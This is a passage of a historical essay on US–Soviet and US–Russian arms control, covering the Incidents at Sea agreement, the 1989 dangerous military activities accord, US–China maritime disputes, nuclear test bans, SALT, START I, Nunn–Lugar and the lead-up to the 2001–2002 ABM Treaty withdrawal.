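The agreement survived the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, which began months after the first review, but its survival does not show that captains followed the rules. Its next test came after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

The following spring the US Navy sent the landing ship USS *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Washington accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April 1980, and reported two more incidents that month. The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it, and Pentagon officials had already discussed moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna.

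*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, changed their minds. Cifrino argued that if the United States postponed the meeting, Moscow could claim that Washington had breached the agreement and insist on renegotiating it. He also pointed out that the review existed to deal with such complaints. The delegation went to Moscow on schedule.

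The Americans showed their displeasure by declining the lavish social programme. Their hosts were offended, and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Reagan's administration kept the meetings equally plain. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in suburban Virginia. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger forbade the 1982 American delegation to travel overnight outside Moscow. The talks themselves remained cordial, so two successive presidents expressed disapproval without giving up the meetings.

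On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 west of Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage, and the United States protested through the agreement's own procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, summarised the message as "cut it out" and said that the Soviets did. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviets very conciliatory at the 1984 review, where they discussed their conduct openly. This is the strongest case for the agreement, because the complaint apparently stopped serious harassment when relations were dreadful, although the evidence for this is the word of American admirals.

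### The Black Sea and the 1989 agreement

The agreement helped much less when the two governments disagreed about the law. In 1979 Carter began a more assertive programme of sending warships to exercise navigation rights that other countries disputed. International law gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage, which lets them cross a country's territorial sea if they do nothing to threaten that country. Washington and Moscow disagreed about where warships could use this right.

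Early in 1988 the Reagan administration sent two warships through waters just off the Crimean Peninsula, and Soviet ships rammed both. The Incidents at Sea agreement covered only the high seas, so its rules did not clearly apply. The Soviet captains were deliberately trying to push out American ships that had entered on purpose, and better signals between the ships would not have changed either side's orders. The two governments dealt with the cause outside the agreement, by negotiating a common interpretation of the law on innocent passage.

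The two countries had meanwhile begun work on a similar agreement for other forces. In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested regular high-level meetings on dangerous encounters over land and in territorial waters. A joint military working group met six times between October 1988 and May 1989, using the 1972 agreement as its model. Crowe and Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, signed the resulting agreement on 12 June 1989, and it took effect on 1 January 1990.

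The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1990) covers four kinds of peacetime activity: entry into the other country's territory by mistake or in distress, the use of lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, dangerous interference with command and control networks, and dangerous obstruction of the other side's forces in a "Special Caution Area". A Special Caution Area is a region that both governments have agreed to treat with extra care.

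Under the provisions on entry, a pilot who realises that engine trouble is forcing him into Soviet airspace is supposed to try to reach Soviet forces by radio. They should then give him instructions and what help they can. If they direct him to land, they must let him contact his embassy as soon as possible, treat him properly and protect his aircraft. Both sides undertake to settle the incident without threatening or using force.

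These rules would not have prevented the 1988 collisions. They cover entry by mistake or in distress, but the American ships had entered Soviet waters deliberately. The agreement also expressly leaves navigation rights unchanged. It set up a Joint Military Commission to meet at least once a year, and either side can leave on six months' written notice without giving a reason. The US Navy's 2008 instruction still required crews to follow the agreement, nearly two decades after it took effect and long after the Soviet Union dissolved.

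### Close passes and missing meetings after 2014

In April 2014, weeks after Russia seized Crimea, Russian aircraft flew close to the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Black Sea. Two Russian attack jets made repeated low passes over the same ship in the Baltic in April 2016. In February 2017, another Russian jet flew within 200 yards of the USS *Porter* at more than 500 knots and a height of 300 feet.

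In 2016 Winkler called such flights "rare hiccups" in the agreement's history. They also revived the old dispute over distances. Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, then chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee, complained that year that the agreement did not specify how close the two sides could come to each other. In August 2017 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov named it among the agreements the two countries could update.

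The Naval Institute essay argued that Washington should consider fixed minimum distances for aircraft. American rules of engagement oblige a captain to defend his ship when an approaching aircraft shows hostile intent, and a fast pass at deck height gives him only seconds to decide whether it does. Radar and satellite navigation now make a distance limit easy to check. The US Navy continued to prefer general rules. A fixed limit would restrict American patrols as well as Russian ones, and it could encourage pilots to fly right up to it.

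The annual meetings became less regular. The essay mentions breaks of several years, and Congress restricted cooperation with the Russian military because of Ukraine. The two navies nevertheless met in Newport, Rhode Island, on 25 July 2017 (U.S. European Command, *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, 2017) and in Washington on 18 July 2019 (U.S. Navy, *INCSEA 2019 Statement*, 2019). The next consultation came two years later (DefenseMirror, *U.S., Russian Navies Discuss Air, Naval Interceptions*), when Rear Admiral Shawn Duane led the American delegation in Moscow on 25 May 2021 (U.S. Navy, 2021). The 2017 and 2019 meetings took place under Trump and the 2021 meeting under Biden, so the consultations survived a change of president even in this difficult period.

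It is unclear whether the navies have held a review since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. If they have not, the agreement has partly lapsed in practice, though captains can still follow its rules and use its signals. In May 2022 Winkler argued for keeping agreements of this kind, although he thought the war had strained relations enough to justify withdrawing from them. His reason was that their negotiators had wanted to prevent a captain's mistake from looking like an act of war when relations were this strained.

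### Why the model fits China poorly

The United States and China have had less success with a similar problem at sea. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane. The Chinese pilot died, and military contacts between the two countries stopped for more than a year. Chinese vessels harassed the American survey ship *Bowditch* in 2001 and 2002, and the surveillance ship *Impeccable* in 2009.

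All this happened even though the two countries had signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provides for regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air, much like the Soviet–American reviews, but lacks the detailed rules of the 1972 agreement. The two navies could in principle add such rules, but Redden and Saunders doubt that this would help, because they think China knows the existing rules and sometimes chooses to break them.

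The incidents took place in China's exclusive economic zone, an area usually extending 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a coastal state has special rights over fish, oil and other resources. Washington, like most governments, regards the zone as open to foreign military ships and aircraft. Beijing considers American surveillance there hostile and illegal, and harasses the ships and planes to discourage it. The dispute therefore resembles the Black Sea collisions more than the encounters the 1972 agreement was good at preventing.

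China also had less to gain from reciprocity. When Redden and Saunders wrote in 2012, the United States patrolled near China far more than China patrolled near the United States. They expected this to change over the next 10 to 15 years as China's navy grew and its interests spread. If China routinely gathered intelligence off other countries' coasts, it would have more reason to want protection for the ships involved.

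Pedrozo (2012), in *U.S.-China Incidents at Sea*, quotes an American chief of naval operations who said that an agreement already existed: "It is called the rules of the road." UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* summarises Pedrozo's own view that a Cold War instrument would cast the US–China relationship in harmful terms, and that China's conduct towards its neighbours gives little reason to trust its promises. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* argues for an agreement, noting that dangerous incidents helped bring about the 1972 one and that encounters with China continued through 2018. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the Soviet Union's desire for its own surveillance ships to operate freely gave it another reason to agree.

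The United States, China and other Pacific countries made some progress on signals in 2014, when they adopted a Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea at a naval conference in Qingdao. gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* describes a draft under which crews would use coloured flares and a list of English terms when they met unexpectedly. The code is only a political commitment. It tells crews how to communicate but does not settle whether a ship has a right to be there.

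The consultation meetings have also been vulnerable. In December 2020 the Chinese delegation did not attend a scheduled session. According to the South China Morning Post's *US and China maritime defence talks to resume after blame game stalled*, the American commander in the region called this proof that China does not honour its agreements, while a Chinese navy spokesman accused the Americans of trying to force a meeting before the two sides had agreed on its topics. In 1980 the American and Soviet navies also had serious complaints against each other, but both attended their scheduled review.

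## Weapon limits that new presidents kept, 1963–2009

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, like the hotline, dates from 1963 and has survived 12 changes of president, even though it restricts what each country may do with its weapons. Its withdrawal clause, as printed by the National Archives, lets any president leave on three months' notice, but none has. New presidents also kept several later limits, including some that were not legally binding at the time.

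### The 1963 test ban

Kennedy wanted to end all nuclear tests. Seismometers of the time could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so a full ban required inspections, and Moscow and Washington could not agree on how many inspectors to allow. In the summer of 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow set the problem aside and finished a narrower treaty in less than a month, according to the Nuclear Museum.

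The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests from a distance. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive particles that aircraft can collect far away. Underground tests remain legal if their debris stays within the testing country's borders. The three governments signed on 5 August 1963, the Senate consented on 24 September, and the treaty took effect on 10 October, as DocsTeach's *Test Ban Treaty* records.

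The Limited Test Ban Treaty did little to restrict the weapons laboratories, because they could still test underground. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests up to 1992 by its own count, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), and only 100 of the 928 in Nevada were atmospheric. The State Department, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, acknowledges that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons". The historian Richard Rhodes adds that it made testing much more expensive, which helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. A president who left the treaty would therefore have gained little for American forces and would have had to justify radioactive fallout to the public.

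### The threshold ban

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974, a month before Nixon resigned. It prohibits underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1974) shows that the limit applied only from 31 March 1976, which gave both sides 21 months to finish testing larger weapons.

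Neither country had ratified the treaty by that date. Each announced separately in 1976 that it would respect the ceiling in the meantime, according to FAS. Gerald Ford was then president, and Carter, Reagan and George H. W. Bush all kept his promise. The treaty took sixteen years to enter into force, and both governments voluntarily observed its central limit for more than fourteen of them.

Ratification took so long mainly because the two sides could not agree on how to measure an explosion. An explosion of a given size shakes the ground more strongly in some kinds of rock than in others, so analysts had to know the geology of the Soviet site to calculate a test's yield from seismic records. Reagan's administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit and refused to proceed with ratification without better verification. In 1988 the two countries held Joint Verification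 Experiments, in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The American method was to time how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with making ratification possible. Negotiators agreed on new verification protocols in June 1990. The Senate consented by 98 votes to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and the treaty took effect on 11 December.

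The treaty renews automatically every five years unless one party gives notice at least six months before the term ends, so unlike New START, it stays in force if a president does nothing. Counting from its entry into force, it last renewed on 11 December 2025, about six weeks after Trump called for new nuclear tests, but the deadline for stopping that renewal had passed in June. The current term runs to December 2030, though either side can still withdraw on six months' notice under the standard withdrawal clause.

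### What new tests would break

At the end of October 2025, Trump said the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Six weeks later, the Congressional Research Service still could not say what policy change, if any, would follow. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told senators in March 2026 that the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like. The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests* reports that officials had not discussed atmospheric tests, which would break the 1963 treaty.

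DiNanno also accused Russia and China of secret underground tests, which both deny, and put the yields of the Chinese tests "in the hundreds of tons", less than one hundredth of the 150-kiloton ceiling. The United States could match the alleged tests without breaking either treaty, provided that no debris crossed a border.

Such a test would end the voluntary moratorium that the United States has observed since 1992. It would also contradict the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion. The United States signed the treaty, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and it has not entered into force. Congress passed a law in 1992 that barred underground tests after September 1996, but the ban lapses if a foreign country tests after that date, and several have.

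The practical obstacles are larger. The government stays ready to conduct a nuclear test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order, and a 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences found that environmental, health and safety rules account for more of that time than the technical work. A president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency.

No American nuclear test had followed by October 2026. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations against China and Russia, and that seismic data on one suspected Chinese test in June 2020 were inconclusive. An underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026 used chemical explosives and was meant to improve NNSA's ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads.

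Comănescu (2026) reported in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* that Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian diplomat, said in November that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing and that Russia would respond proportionately to any foreign test. The danger to the 1974 treaty is a chain of such responses. But yields would have to grow more than a hundredfold to reach the treaty's ceiling, so it could easily stay intact through a new era of small tests.

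### SALT I and SALT II without legal force

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze missile launchers at the number already built or under construction, so the two sides' limits were unequal. A protocol allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 launchers on submarines and the United States up to 710, which helps explain why Congress demanded equal limits in the next agreement. The Interim Agreement did not limit bombers, where the United States was ahead, or the number of warheads a missile could carry.

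When the agreement expired in October 1977, under Carter, the two governments separately stated that they would each keep observing its limits if the other did. Ford's administration had handled the threshold ban in much the same way the year before. Carter did not need a new agreement or a vote in Congress, but his successors could also drop the limits without formally withdrawing from anything.

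SALT II, which Carter signed in June 1979, set equal ceilings for both countries. The most contested ceilings applied to missiles with several warheads, each of which could strike a different target. Each country could have up to 820 launchers for such missiles on land, and up to 1,200 on land and submarines combined. A third ceiling of 1,320 covered these launchers plus bombers that carried cruise missiles.

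Reagan campaigned against SALT II in 1980 and later set out his objections in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986). When Carter signed the treaty, the United States had 550 land-based launchers for multiple-warhead missiles and the Soviet Union had about 600, so the ceiling of 820 let both build more. The treaty also let the Soviet Union keep all its heaviest missiles, and it counted launchers rather than the warheads that would do the damage. The number of Soviet missile warheads grew from about 7,000 to more than 9,000 in the seven years after the signing.

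Yet in 1982 Reagan decided not to "undercut" SALT II or the expired Interim Agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He wanted a better atmosphere for the upcoming talks on reducing long-range weapons. He may also have been willing because the ceiling of 1,200 multiple-warhead launchers on land and at sea barely constrained his military build-up at first. By his own figures, the United States had about 1,050 in 1979.

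Staying within the ceiling meant giving up older weapons as the new Trident submarines entered service, each carrying 24 multiple-warhead missiles. By June 1985, the next Trident was about to take the United States past the limit. Reagan stayed within it by dismantling an older submarine, the USS *Sam Rayburn*, and called this going "the extra mile". In return, he asked the Soviet Union to correct its violations, reverse its build-up and negotiate seriously.

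His decision satisfied few people. The Soviet government accused the United States of gradually "crawling" out of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected that the United States was obeying an unratified agreement as though it were law. SALT II would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if it had been ratified.

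On 27 May 1986, with another Trident submarine about to begin sea trials, Reagan announced that he would no longer base American forces on the SALT limits. His main complaint was the SS-25, a mobile Soviet missile. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based long-range missile, and Reagan counted the SS-25 as a second, while Moscow called it a permitted modernisation of an older design. He also objected that the Soviet Union was encrypting the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, which made them harder to assess. His third complaint, about a radar at Krasnoyarsk, concerned the ABM Treaty.

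The growth in Soviet warheads strengthened Reagan's case that SALT II was weak, but it did not in itself violate the treaty, which set no ceiling on total warheads. His own statement put Soviet forces "within a few launchers" of both the 820 and the 1,200 limits. So when Reagan gave up the main numerical ceilings, they were still holding and had begun to restrict Soviet deployments as well.

Reagan stopped observing the SALT II limits in stages. The navy retired two more old submarines that summer because, he said, refuelling them was not worth the money. That kept the United States technically within the treaty until the air force fitted its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles, which would break the 1,320 ceiling. According to a White House memo published by the Office of the Historian, neither Secretary of State George Shultz nor Defense Secretary Weinberger would be happy with the plan.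 Shultz was more inclined to keep the limits and Weinberger to drop them, so the delay probably served as a compromise.

The bomber entered service in late November. Reagan had promised that the United States would not deploy more long-range missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union, so dropping the SALT II limits had little immediate effect on the size of either force. Dropping them required no formal notice and no claim that the country's supreme interests were in danger. Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted an official who said that SALT II would "no longer be a benchmark".

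### START I, from Reagan to Obama

The talks that Reagan had wanted to protect took nine years to produce a treaty. Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983, when the United States deployed intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and returned in 1985. Reagan left office before they finished. His former vice president, George H. W. Bush, signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, with Mikhail Gorbachev on 31 July 1991.

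The treaty required each side to cut down to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Because neither side would let the other look inside every missile, the treaty assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and each country multiplied that number by the missiles of that type it had deployed. Fifty American Peacekeeper missiles, for example, counted as 50 delivery vehicles and, at ten warheads each, 500 warheads.

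A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as a single warhead, even if it could hold a dozen or more weapons, because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poorly suited to a surprise attack. A country could therefore comply with the treaty and still have well over 6,000 actual warheads. But counting this way made verification manageable. Satellites could help count launchers, and inspectors needed only to check that a missile they had chosen carried no more warheads than its type allowed.

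START I is probably the longest treaty in history, according to Sokov's *START I Treaty*. Much of it consists of protocols on inspections, notifications and the destruction of missiles, along with data on each side's forces. The two sides exchanged this data regularly and reported changes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Inspectors visited bases at short notice to check the declared data, a practice that built on the INF Treaty of 1987. The treaty also restricted the encryption of flight-test data and required each side to hand over recordings, which addressed one of Reagan's 1986 complaints. A standing commission met to settle disputes.

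The Soviet Union dissolved less than five months after the signing. Its long-range weapons were now in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and a treaty with Russia alone would have left thousands of warheads outside the limits. On 23 May 1992, in Lisbon, the United States and the four new states signed a protocol that made them all parties to the treaty. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also committed to joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons.

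The Senate consented in October 1992, and the Russian parliament followed on 4 November. But Russia would not complete ratification until the other three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Ukraine held out for security assurances and payment for its warheads. Clinton inherited the problem and had a strong reason to rescue his Republican predecessor's treaty, because its failure could have left three additional nuclear powers. In January 1994 he reached a deal with the Russian and Ukrainian presidents in which Ukraine agreed to send its warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel and security assurances. The five parties exchanged their instruments of ratification in Budapest on 5 December 1994, and START I entered into force that day.

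The parties made the START I cuts in three phases and finished by the deadline of 5 December 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*. George W. Bush was about to leave the ABM Treaty but remained in START I. In 2002 he and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, a short agreement that set a lower warhead limit. It had no inspections of its own, so both governments relied on START I's inspections to monitor each other.

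START I had a fifteen-year term. NTI's *START I* notes that the parties could have extended it by five years at a time if they all agreed. Russia and the United States preferred a new treaty, but START II had never entered into force, and Obama took office less than eleven months before START I was due to expire on 5 December 2009. His negotiators missed that deadline, and he signed New START four months later. The two governments had promised to continue in the spirit of the old treaty, but its inspections stopped when it expired, and American inspectors did not return to Russian bases until 2011.

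### The 1991 cuts and Nunn–Lugar

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev and failed. Bush worried about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke apart, especially the small, short-range ones that START I did not cover. On 27 September he announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and would take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited Gorbachev to respond, and eight days later Gorbachev announced similar cuts. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, added more in January 1992.

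Bush could act this quickly because his cuts were voluntary, so the law that sends binding weapon limits to Congress did not apply. His successors have largely left the cuts in place. But neither side agreed to inspections, so outsiders cannot easily check American officials' later claim that Russia did not carry out all its pledges. A president can also reverse the American cuts without giving notice. In 2018 Trump's first administration proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which would restore part of what Bush had removed.

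As the Soviet Union collapsed late in 1991, Senator Nunn, who had earlier pressed for a crisis centre, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, won approval from Congress to spend up to $400 million of the defence budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The Nunn–Lugar programme paid for secure transport and storage of warheads, and for the equipment and crews that cut up missiles, bombers and submarines. This helped Russia and the other three states meet the START I limits.

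Congress had to vote on the money every year, which gave its members a regular say that they did not have over a treaty once the Senate had consented to it. American companies won many of the contracts, so some of the money went to members' own states. This must have helped the programme, though fear of stolen warheads would probably have kept it going anyway. Congressional control could also delay work. The law required the president to certify each year that Russia was committed to complying with its arms control agreements. George W. Bush reviewed the programme on taking office and kept it, but new projects stalled in 2002 because his administration would not certify this. Congress then let him waive the requirement.

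Russia began to end the arrangement in October 2012, during Obama's presidency, when it announced that it would not renew the underlying agreement on the existing terms, which gave American contractors broad protection from liability. By then Russia could pay for more of the work itself and had grown less willing to admit Americans to sensitive sites. The agreement expired in June 2013, and a narrower one replaced it. At the end of 2014, after the seizure of Crimea had badly damaged relations, Russia halted most of the remaining joint work on its nuclear sites. Congress continued to fund the programme in other countries.

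## The end of the ABM Treaty, 2001–2002

The test bans and START I left presidents free to build most of the weapons they wanted. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was more restrictive because it stopped the United States from defending its territory against missiles. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and the Senate consented to ratification that August by 88 votes to 2. George W. Bush, the sixth president to inherit the treaty, gave notice of withdrawal during his first year in office.

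### Why the two sides banned defences

In January 1967 Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to Kosygin about missile defence, in a letter that Perkovich quotes in *No Losers*. Johnson said that Congress and the public were pressing him to build defences and to enlarge the forces that could penetrate Soviet ones. He warned that if he gave way, Moscow would feel compelled to do the same, and both countries would face "colossal costs" without being much safer. Kosygin disagreed at first. When they met in New Jersey that June, he argued that defensive weapons save lives and that limiting offensive ones made more sense.

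An example with invented numbers shows how a defence can leave a country worse off. Suppose country B believes it must be able to land 100 warheads on country A to deter an attack, and it has exactly 100. A then builds 100 interceptors. B's planners can't know how well these work, so they assume that every interceptor will destroy a warhead and double their force to 200. If each missile carries ten warheads, that takes only ten more missiles. If the interceptors work half the time, they would stop 50 warheads and 150 would get through, 50 more than before A built the defence.

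The argument depends on the assumptions that B will choose to respond and that extra warheads cost less than extra interceptors. Critics of the treaty later challenged the first assumption more successfully than the second.

According to the text published by FAS, the ABM Treaty barred each side from defending its national territory or providing "a base for such a defense". Each could keep two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down in 1976, after a few months of operation.

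Most of the other rules were meant to stop either side from preparing a larger defence and then deploying it quickly. Neither could develop, test or deploy missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Neither could upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles to stop long-range missiles, or transfer missile defences to allies. The treaty also restricted radars, because a nationwide defence needs very large ones, which take years to build and are easy to see from space. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country, facing outwards, where they could detect an attack but were badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior.

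Each side monitored the other's compliance with the ABM Treaty using its own satellites and sensors, without inspectors. A Standing Consultative Commission heard complaints, and the parties reviewed the treaty every five years. The treaty had no end date, and its standard withdrawal clause required six months' notice.

### Reagan's shield and the Krasnoyarsk radar

In the March 1983 speech that launched his Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan asked, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" The initiative was a research programme on interceptors, lasers and other devices, many of them for use in space. The ABM Treaty's ban on testing space-based defences obstructed the programme, and in October 1985 his administration announced a new interpretation of the text.

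The dispute was over the word "currently" in Article II, which describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that this limited the main bans to 1972 technology. Lasers, which work on "other physical principles", came under a separate agreed statement that called for discussions about limiting them. On this broad reading, the United States could therefore develop and test them in space. On the traditional, narrow reading, "currently" only described the equipment of the time, and the ban on space-based systems covered any device that did the same job.

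The narrow reading is more convincing. The negotiators would have had little reason to ban space-based versions of 1972 equipment, which nobody was close to building, while allowing tests of the lasers that might work there. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating and ratification records and rejected the broad reading in 1987, and Congress made the programme's funding conditional on following the narrow one. Reagan still claimed that the broad reading was legally correct but kept his tests within the narrow one.

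The Soviet Union, meanwhile, was violating the treaty. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. Washington pursued the complaint for six years, until Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted in October 1989 that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviet Union then dismantled it. FAS's summary credits the consultative commission with settling earlier American complaints, but the Soviet reversal on Krasnoyarsk probably owed more to Gorbachev, who wanted better relations and START I. A material breach might have given Reagan or George H. W. Bush a legal ground for leaving the treaty, but neither used it.

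### After the Soviet Union

George H. W. Bush tried to loosen the treaty. In a September 1991 speech, he gave up most short-range nuclear weapons and asked Soviet leaders to permit limited non-nuclear defences against small missile attacks "whatever their source". The speech appears in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2026). Yeltsin went further the following January and proposed a joint global defence. Moscow may never again have been so willing to amend the treaty. The two governments were still discussing the proposal when Bush lost the 1992 election, and Clinton did not pursue it.

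The Soviet collapse also raised the question of whether the treaty still existed. Two Washington lawyers told Congress in May 1999 that it did not, because one of its two parties had disappeared and nobody could now carry it out as agreed, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The ABM Treaty with Russia*. About 40 members of Congress had sued on similar grounds, but the court declined to rule until they and the administration had tried harder to settle the matter politically. Clinton, like George H. W. Bush before him, held that the treaty remained in force.

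His negotiators had the more practical task of deciding which missile defences the treaty restricted. It allowed defences against shorter-range missiles, such as the Scuds that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, so long as they could not stop long-range missiles, but it did not define the difference. In September 1997 the two sides agreed that a country could deploy interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres a second if it tested them only against targets with speeds of up to 5 kilometres a second and ranges of up to 3,500 kilometres. Warheads from intercontinental missiles arrive at about 7 kilometres a second, so nobody could be confident that such a system would stop them. The negotiators settled only the limits on targets for faster interceptors, and left each side to judge whether its own systems complied.

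A separate memorandum named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. Republican senators wanted a vote on these agreements so they could defeat them, but Clinton never submitted them.

That also blocked START II, which George H. W. Bush and Yeltsin had signed in January 1993. It would have cut each country to 3,000 to 3,500 long-range warheads and banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia would have had to give up its ten-warhead missiles, the cheapest way to overwhelm a defence, so its parliament wanted the ABM Treaty secure first. When parliament approved START II in April 2000, it made Russia's ratification conditional on American approval of the 1997 agreements. Putin told the news agency Interfax in March 2001 that the ABM Treaty was like an axle to which other agreements were attached, Russian Life reported.

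### How support in Washington eroded

In 1995 American intelligence agencies estimated that no new country would be able to hit the mainland United States with a long-range missile for 15 years. Republicans in Congress distrusted the estimate and set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary. It concluded in July 1998 that North Korea or Iran could have such a missile within about five years of deciding to build one, and that Washington might not know when they had decided. Weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put its satellite into orbit, but the launch made the commission's warning much harder to dismiss.

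A defence that is hopeless against Russia may work against a small attacker. If North Korea fired five warheads, the United States could fire four interceptors at each. If each interceptor independently had a 50% chance of hitting, each warhead would have a one in sixteen chance of getting through, and the chance of stopping all five would be about 72%. The treaty banned this defence too, because it would have protected the whole country.

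In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 for a bill on national missile defence. The resulting law, the *National Missile Defense Act of 1999*, made it US policy to deploy a defence against "limited ballistic missile attack" as soon as the technology allowed. Clinton had opposed the original bill but accepted it after senators added amendments that made deployment subject to the normal budget process and supported further negotiated cuts in nuclear weapons, as he explained in his *Statement on National Missile Defense Legislation* (1999).

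Despite the near-unanimous vote, politicians disagreed about what the bill meant. Some Republicans said that it obliged the government to build the system. According to the Arms Control Association, Clinton said when he signed it in July that he would decide the following year, based on the technology, the threat, the cost and arms control. Thielmann (2009), in *Looking Back*, points out that the law authorised no programme and provided no money, and that people have wrongly cited it as proof that Congress wanted missile defence urgently and without conditions. Yet he also calls it an important milestone towards withdrawal. Both descriptions are fair, because the law did not tell Clinton to leave the treaty but did commit the country to a defence that the treaty prohibited.

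Clinton tried to resolve the conflict by amending the treaty in phases, first to allow a limited system in Alaska. Rumsfeld compared this to "cutting off the tail of a dog an inch at a time". Russia had little reason to agree to a first change when Washington had already said it would ask for more. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, promised to block any deal Clinton reached in his last months. Two of the first three attempts to intercept a target failed, and on 1 September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

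### Inside the Bush administration

Bush wanted missile defences, but it was not certain in early 2001 that he would leave the treaty to get them. Much of the detail comes from officials who worked for withdrawal and celebrated it at the Heritage Foundation ten years later. Haislmaier and Holmes (2013) published the officials' remarks as *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*.

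Robert Joseph, who handled the issue at the National Security Council, recalled that within days of the inauguration the White House sent new talking points to every department and embassy. In them, the administration described the ABM Treaty as a relic of the Cold War, whereas Clinton's officials had called it the cornerstone of strategic stability. In May, Bush spoke of the need to "move beyond" the treaty. When John Rood, who had just joined Joseph's staff, asked what that meant, Joseph told him they still had to define it. The phrase could cover an amended treaty, a phased departure or complete withdrawal.

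Secretary of State Colin Powell wanted the smallest adjustment to the treaty that would allow the planned tests. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, seemed open to this and asked for a paper on the necessary amendments. Rood went through the treaty article by article and made as few changes as he could, but changing even a handful of words reversed its meaning. The ban on a national defence had to become permission for one, and the articles on upgrading other weapons and on transfers to allies needed the same reversal. To Rood's knowledge, Rice never raised the idea of amending the treaty again.

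The paper was clever, but its argument concerned the broad programme its authors favoured. A single exception for a limited number of interceptors in Alaska, similar to Clinton's proposal, would have left most of the treaty in force. It is unclear whether Russia would have accepted even that.

Powell tried again. He arranged for American officials to brief General Yuri Baluyevsky, the deputy chief of the Russian General Staff, on the planned tests, hoping Russia would agree that they did not violate the treaty. Baluyevsky replied that they clearly would. Rood thought Baluyevsky was right, and said that violating the treaty was the point of the tests.

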